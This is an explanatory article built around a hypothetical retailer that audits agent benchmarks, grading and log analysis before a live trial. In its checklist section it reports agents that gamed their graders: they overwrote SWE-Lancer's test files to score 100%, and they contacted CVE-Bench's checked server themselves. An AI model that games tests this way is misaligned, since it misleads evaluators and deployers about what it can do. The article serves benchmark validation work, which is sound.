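A hypothetical furniture retailer handles 30,000 customer-service conversations a month and wants an agent to deal with deliveries, returns and refunds. A public leaderboard runs each agent five times on each of 100 customer-service tasks and publishes the logs. Agent A leads with 81% and Agent B has 77%, so the retailer is inclined to buy A.

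### Stating the claim

The retailer needs to know how an agent would perform on the retailer's own tasks, but the leaderboard ranks agents on someone else's. The retailer might write its claim as: "Connected to our order system and following our returns policy, the agent will correctly resolve at least 70% of the conversations we give it, and will propose an improper refund in fewer than one in 1,000." Writing the claim out makes it clear that a score of 81% doesn't measure how often the agent would propose improper refunds.

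The next step is a validity argument, which lists everything that must be true for the score to support the claim. For the retailer, the recorded passes must be real. The agent must have earned them in ways that would also work at the retailer, and it must do about as well in the retailer's software. The benchmark's tasks must resemble the retailer's, and a pass must mean that the customer got the right result. This follows Messick's principle that people validate a particular use of a score, not the test itself. If any of these conditions is false, the score no longer supports the claim, so the retailer can start with whichever is easiest to test.

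Stating a claim in advance stops people from adjusting it to fit the results, but it doesn't make the grader valid. Before running an experiment on their benchmark, ComtradeBench, Zhang and colleagues committed to a grader and a prediction that steadily worsening conditions would hurt agents more than constant conditions of the same average difficulty. GPT-5's results under that grader confirmed the prediction by a small margin, but the difference disappeared when they compared the same submissions with the true records.

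### Official guidance

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released a draft guide to benchmark evaluations, AI 800-2, in January 2026. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, adoption is voluntary, and the intended readers include technical staff at companies that deploy or develop AI. The draft covers choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results.

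The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* in July 2026. The guidance advises evaluators to decide why they are testing, then define the ability they want to measure, and only then choose a benchmark. It also advises them to record whether the benchmark measures that ability directly, measures something related, as the retailer's leaderboard does, or predicts a later outcome.

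The network's guidance does not cover how to interpret results or the special problems of testing agents, and the retailer needs help with both. For agents, it refers readers to NIST's draft, METR's example protocol and academic work, including the checklist by Zhu and colleagues.

Another NIST draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (August 2026), describes a four-stage method for building an assessment from scratch, starting with an organisation's own objectives. (TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation.) A commentary on the draft in Corporate Compliance Insights warns that organisations can become very good at proving they completed an assessment without proving they assessed the right risk. The same could happen with any list of checks, including the table above.

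### Baselines, a reference solver and forged submissions

The retailer downloads the benchmark and runs an agent that does nothing. This agent passes 12 of the 100 tasks. The retailer also runs a reference solver, a script that carries out the known correct actions and should pass every task. The script passes 94. The retailer drops the other six because either the task or the grader is broken in each.

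A reference solver can't find every broken task, because it usually comes from the same answer key as the grader. On τ-bench's airline tasks, a script that replayed the listed actions would produce the expected database state even where those actions break the airline's policy. To catch such errors, someone also has to solve the tasks without seeing the key.

The UK's AI Security Institute, under its earlier name, required agent evaluations submitted to its test suite to include a log of a leading model or a person completing at least one sample, or one per category if there are several (Black, Arbeid and colleagues, *Autonomous Systems Evaluation Standard*). Such a log shows that the evaluation can work, but not that every task does. The standard also recommends asking an expert how they would do the task, because experts often have tools that make it easier than the designers think.

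Another easy test is to give the grader work of known quality. Zhang and colleagues built a tool that submits a correct result, an empty one, an invented one, one full of duplicates, and one whose description contradicts its contents. ComtradeBench's original grader scored invented records as highly as correct ones, but deducted 0.398 out of 1 when correct records came with a contradictory description.

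They ran a similar test on one of the graders of the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, which tests whether models call software tools correctly. The test didn't need a language model, so it cost almost nothing. The grader accepted the correct call for all 400 entries and rejected all 1,600 incorrect ones. But it only compares each call with a written specification and never runs it, so the result doesn't show that the calls would work.

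### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

Zhu and colleagues turned checks like these into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist. They drew on 17 widely used benchmarks, faults that other researchers had reported, and their own experience building benchmarks. UIUC Kang Lab's *Agentic Benchmark Checklist v1* has 43 items in three parts.

| Part | Items | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Task validity | 10 | The agent can't reach the answers; no data remains from earlier runs; a reference solver can complete every task |
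| Outcome validity | 20 | Code tests cover unusual inputs; the expected result is hard to guess; there is evidence that a judging model agrees with people |
| Reporting | 13 | Results have confidence intervals; the makers estimate the effect of known flaws; they report the score of an agent that does nothing |

Most of the outcome items apply only to certain graders. For example, the items on code tests don't apply to a benchmark that compares databases. Each applicable item is scored 1 or 0, and a benchmark's score for each part is the average of those item scores.

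Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had flaws in task validity and seven in outcome validity, so at least four had both. All ten had gaps in reporting, and eight came with no acknowledgement of weaknesses in their design or implementation. The most extreme case was SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs. Agents could overwrite the files containing the tests and score 100% without doing any of the work.

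The checklist also helped researchers repair CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can attack websites. Fixing its faulty log search removed 32.5 points of overestimation, and the reported overall reduction of 33 points seems to be this figure rounded up. The researchers found the other fault while checking that the tasks could be solved, when they noticed that agents kept passing one kind of attack. The grader only checked whether a particular server had been contacted, so agents could pass by contacting it themselves instead of making the website do it. Success rates fell by 10% after the researchers blocked this.

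The repair is good evidence that the checklist can help people find serious faults, although experts working without it might have found the same ones. The checklist's scores are harder to interpret, because every item in a part counts equally. A benchmark whose only task-validity fault was the one in SWE-Lancer would score 90 out of 100 for task validity, the same as one that merely failed to specify its software versions.

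The conditions behind the checklist are also ideals. Task validity and outcome validity are defined with "if and only if", but no finite set of tests can reject every wrong program. Users need to know how often a grader errs, but a yes-or-no item doesn't give a rate. Zhu and colleagues had to run separate experiments to measure the effects of the faults they found.

They also have not shown that benchmarks with higher checklist scores better predict behaviour in deployment. None of the 43 items covers whether scores match results outside the benchmark, and a flawless test of airline bookings could still be a poor guide to how an agent handles furniture returns. Caban nevertheless uses the checklist results to estimate the loss from flawed tasks when multiplying losses across stages. This assumes that the share of failed items equals the share of lost signal, and there is no evidence for that.

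The retailer should therefore use the checklist as a list of questions and look at which items failed, ignoring the total.

### Auditing grades in both directions

For each agent, the retailer draws 40 recorded passes and 40 recorded failures at random and has staff regrade them without seeing the original grade. A simple random sample of 80 runs would contain only about 15 of agent A's recorded failures, too few to measure how often the grader rejects good work.

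If S is the recorded score, w the share of audited passes that were wrong, and r the share of audited failures that were right, the corrected estimate is

S(1 − w) + (1 − S)r

| | Recorded score | Passes that were wrong | Failures that were right | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 81% | 6 of 40 | 4 of 40 | 71% |
| Agent B | 77% | 2 of 40 | 12 of 40 | 80% |

B is now ahead by about 9 points, but the standard error of that difference is between 5 and 6 points, so the audit doesn't establish that B is better. It does mean that A's four-point leaderboard lead is no longer a reason to choose A.

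Staff can also disagree about grades, and some of their agreement will be due to chance. Two people who each passed a random 90% of the attempts would agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). A common correction is Cohen's κ (kappa):

κ = (pₒ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. If the two people agree 85% of the time, κ is only (0.85 − 0.82)/0.18, or about 0.17. The formula is the same as the correction for a trivial baseline, with chance agreement as the baseline.

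Caban proposes a minimum of 0.80, on a closely related statistic, for scores that decide whether to deploy an agent. This minimum is a convention that nobody has derived from deployment results. Of the 55 papers on evaluation that Caban surveyed, 26 reported no agreement statistic corrected for chance, so readers have nothing to compare with the minimum. Caban also cites a study by Gurram in which a grader that searched for text had a κ of 0.049 with each of two human graders, while the two humans had a κ of 0.835 with each other.

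### Four principles of log analysis

Regrading shows that A's passes were wrong more often than B's, but finding out why requires studying the logs. Kirgis and colleagues propose four principles for doing this.

The checks start with choosing what to measure, because that determines which errors matter. If a retailer wants to know whether an agent ever reveals one customer's address to another, the search should flag anything suspicious, even if that produces false alarms, because such leaks would be rare and easy to confirm by hand. If the retailer instead wants to estimate how often an agent misreads the returns policy, false alarms distort the estimate as much as missed cases do.

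The log has to contain everything needed to judge the agent's behaviour. This includes the full instructions the agent received, because without them nobody can tell whether it broke a rule. Those instructions may be spread across the benchmark, the scaffold and the model provider's settings.

The third principle is to use labels that people have checked. An evaluator begins with a broad question, reads some logs, and gradually turns the question into a written rule for deciding whether the behaviour occurred. A judging model can then apply the rule to all the logs. People should check a sample of its decisions, preferably on logs that nobody used to write the rule.

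Finally, the evaluator compares how often the labelled behaviour occurs in passes and in failures. If nearly all the cheating happened in runs that failed anyway, it hardly inflated the score. Suppose A looked up the customer's order before acting in 400 of its 500 runs and passed 360 of them (90%), but passed 45 of the other 100 (45%). A was twice as likely to pass when it looked up the order, but it may have skipped the lookup mainly on tasks that were harder for other reasons. To find out whether the lookup itself helps, the retailer would have to rerun the tasks with A instructed to do it every time.

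One objection to log analysis is that logs can run to millions of tokens, and the money spent analysing them might be better spent on more runs or tasks. Kirgis and colleagues reply that a judging model reads each log only a few times, whereas an agent processes its growing record at every step. They also think that people learn more from reading a few logs closely than from extra runs.

*Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes how researchers at the UK AI Security Institute studied 6,390 logs and found refusals and faulty tool use. The agents were instructed to call a tool on every turn, but the institute found that two of them did so less than half the time. Extra runs would have repeated these faults without explaining them.

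A harder objection is that the judging models also need judging, and each new judge could need another. Kirgis and colleagues answer that looking for one specific behaviour in a log is much easier than acting sensibly over thousands of steps, so a model that is unreliable as an agent can still be good at reading logs.

A judging model's reliability depends on the question it is asked. Caban had three language models read 55 research papers and compared their answers with his own. On which agreement statistic each paper reported, agreement was 0.834, on a scale where the proposed minimum is 0.80. On whether that statistic suited the study's design, agreement was 0.536. The models also had to quote evidence for their answers, and 8% to 10% of the quotations could not be found in the papers. The same problems probably arise with agent logs, so "Did the agent issue a refund after day 30?" is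 a safer question for a judging model than "Did the agent handle the refund well?" Having people check a sample of the model's answers avoids the need for another model to judge the first, and a program can check that each quotation appears in the log.

Better benchmarks would reduce but not eliminate the need for these checks, because designers can't foresee every shortcut. NIST advises evaluators to close loopholes and state clear rules in the task instructions, and also to review logs for cheating.

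### Repeating runs in the retailer's own scaffold

The next check costs money because the retailer has to run the agents. The retailer puts A and B in its own scaffold, with its own tools, and runs each agent five times on every task that passed the audit.

Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), which draws on the reliability study by Rabanser and colleagues, urges NIST to treat repeated runs as a basic requirement rather than an optional setting. It also recommends the study's other tests, such as rewording the requests, and gives a reason to audit the grading before running these tests. An agent that confidently solves a task looks overconfident if a faulty answer key marks it wrong. When the Princeton researchers removed the faulty tasks from τ-bench, nearly every agent's confidence matched its results better.

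An agent's average score can hide its worst runs, which matter most to a customer. Across 50 runs on ComtradeBench, GPT-5 averaged 0.930 and Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 0.924, but GPT-5's worst run scored 0 while Haiku's scored 0.787. The retailer should therefore check each agent's worst runs as well as its average.

Suppose B passes 77% of attempts in the retailer's scaffold and A passes 68%, and that rewording the requests lowers each score by about three points. B becomes the main candidate. Whether 77% is good enough depends on how the retailer plans to use the agent. As the Princeton researchers point out, an agent with 90% accuracy may be suitable for assisting staff but not for working alone.

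### Validity cards

Zhang and colleagues summarise an audit in a validity card, which marks each check as "pass", "fail" or "not probed". A check that nobody ran never counts as a pass. The card also gives the strongest claim the results support.

| Grader | Scaffold | Strongest permitted claim | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separates correct work from bad work | Leaves the tested decisions to the model, and the run can be repeated exactly | The model has the ability | ComtradeBench after repair |
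| Separates correct work from bad work | Not controlled | This model and scaffold perform this well together | τ-bench |
| Checks calls against a specification | Not probed | The calls meet the specification | Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard |
| Checks format and the agent's own report | Makes the decisions itself | The agent's report has the right form | ComtradeBench before repair |

Most leaderboard scores probably support, at best, a claim about a model and scaffold together. This matters little to the retailer, because it wants a working system and has tested B in the scaffold it plans to use.

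The card covers only ability and performance on the benchmark, so the retailer adds two lines, one for how closely the benchmark resembles its work and one for results with real customers. Both lines are still marked "not probed".

### Comparing the tasks with the retailer's work

The retailer sorts 200 of its past conversations by subject. About 45% concern deliveries, 30% concern returns, and 25% concern damaged furniture, usually with photographs. The leaderboard has no tasks with photographs, so its results don't support any claim about how an agent would handle conversations about damage. The retailer decides that staff will keep handling those conversations.

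The retailer then writes 150 tasks based on past conversations about deliveries and returns. It also adds tasks in which customers press for refunds after the deadline or ask about a neighbour's order. Kirgis and colleagues argue that deployers should help choose the targets for safety tests, because they know best which failures matter and how many they can tolerate.

The retailer will want to improve the agent's instructions during testing, so it needs to measure the final result on tasks it didn't use to improve them. The International Network suggests starting with a handful of tasks for exploration, then using 70% to 80% for tuning and 20% to 30% for the final test. With 150 tasks, that could mean 5 for exploration, 105 for tuning and 40 for the final test.

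B passes 32 of the 40 final tasks, or 80%, with a 95% interval from about 65% to 90%. Because the interval extends below 70%, the result doesn't establish the 70% in the retailer's claim. The network describes its percentages as a rule of thumb, and a retailer with simple instructions to tune might do better with 40 tasks for tuning and 105 for the final test. An 80% pass rate on 105 tasks would have an interval from about 71% to 87%.

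### A limited trial

The retailer can answer the remaining questions only by trying the agents with real customers. It has about 22,500 conversations a month about deliveries and returns. It randomly assigns 10% of them (2,250) to B and another 10% to A, and leaves the others with staff. Before starting, it writes down its forecast that B will resolve about 80% of its conversations and do better than A. If the forecast is right, the customers assigned to A will get somewhat worse service, but without A in the trial the retailer wouldn't learn whether its tests had picked the better agent. With 2,250 conversations each, a difference of five percentage points would be clear within a month.

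The retailer measures success without relying on the judging model it used in its tests. It counts how many customers come back with the same problem within a week, and has staff review a random sample of conversations.

During the trial, a member of staff must approve every refund. This prevents most of the harm, and each refund that staff reject counts as a failure. To be 95% confident that the agent proposes an improper refund in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations, the retailer needs about 3,000 conversations without an improper proposal, which would take six weeks at B's share. A single improper proposal would raise that number to about 4,700. If reviewers catch only half of the improper proposals, the retailer needs twice as many conversations in which they find none.

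Suppose B resolves 74% of its conversations in the first month, with an interval from about 72% to 76%, and A resolves 67%. The forecast ranked the agents correctly but was six points too high for B. After six weeks without an improper proposal, the retailer can make its original claim about B for deliveries and returns. It can't extend the claim to damaged furniture, or to customers who push harder once they learn that an agent is answering.

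The retailer can then raise B's share of conversations in steps and let B issue small refunds alone, while staff keep reviewing a random sample. The retailer should also record the exact model version and provider, since the International Network warns that providers may serve the same model with different capabilities. When the model, the instructions or the returns policy changes, the retailer should reduce B's share and rerun its own tasks, keeping the share smaller until it has the new results.
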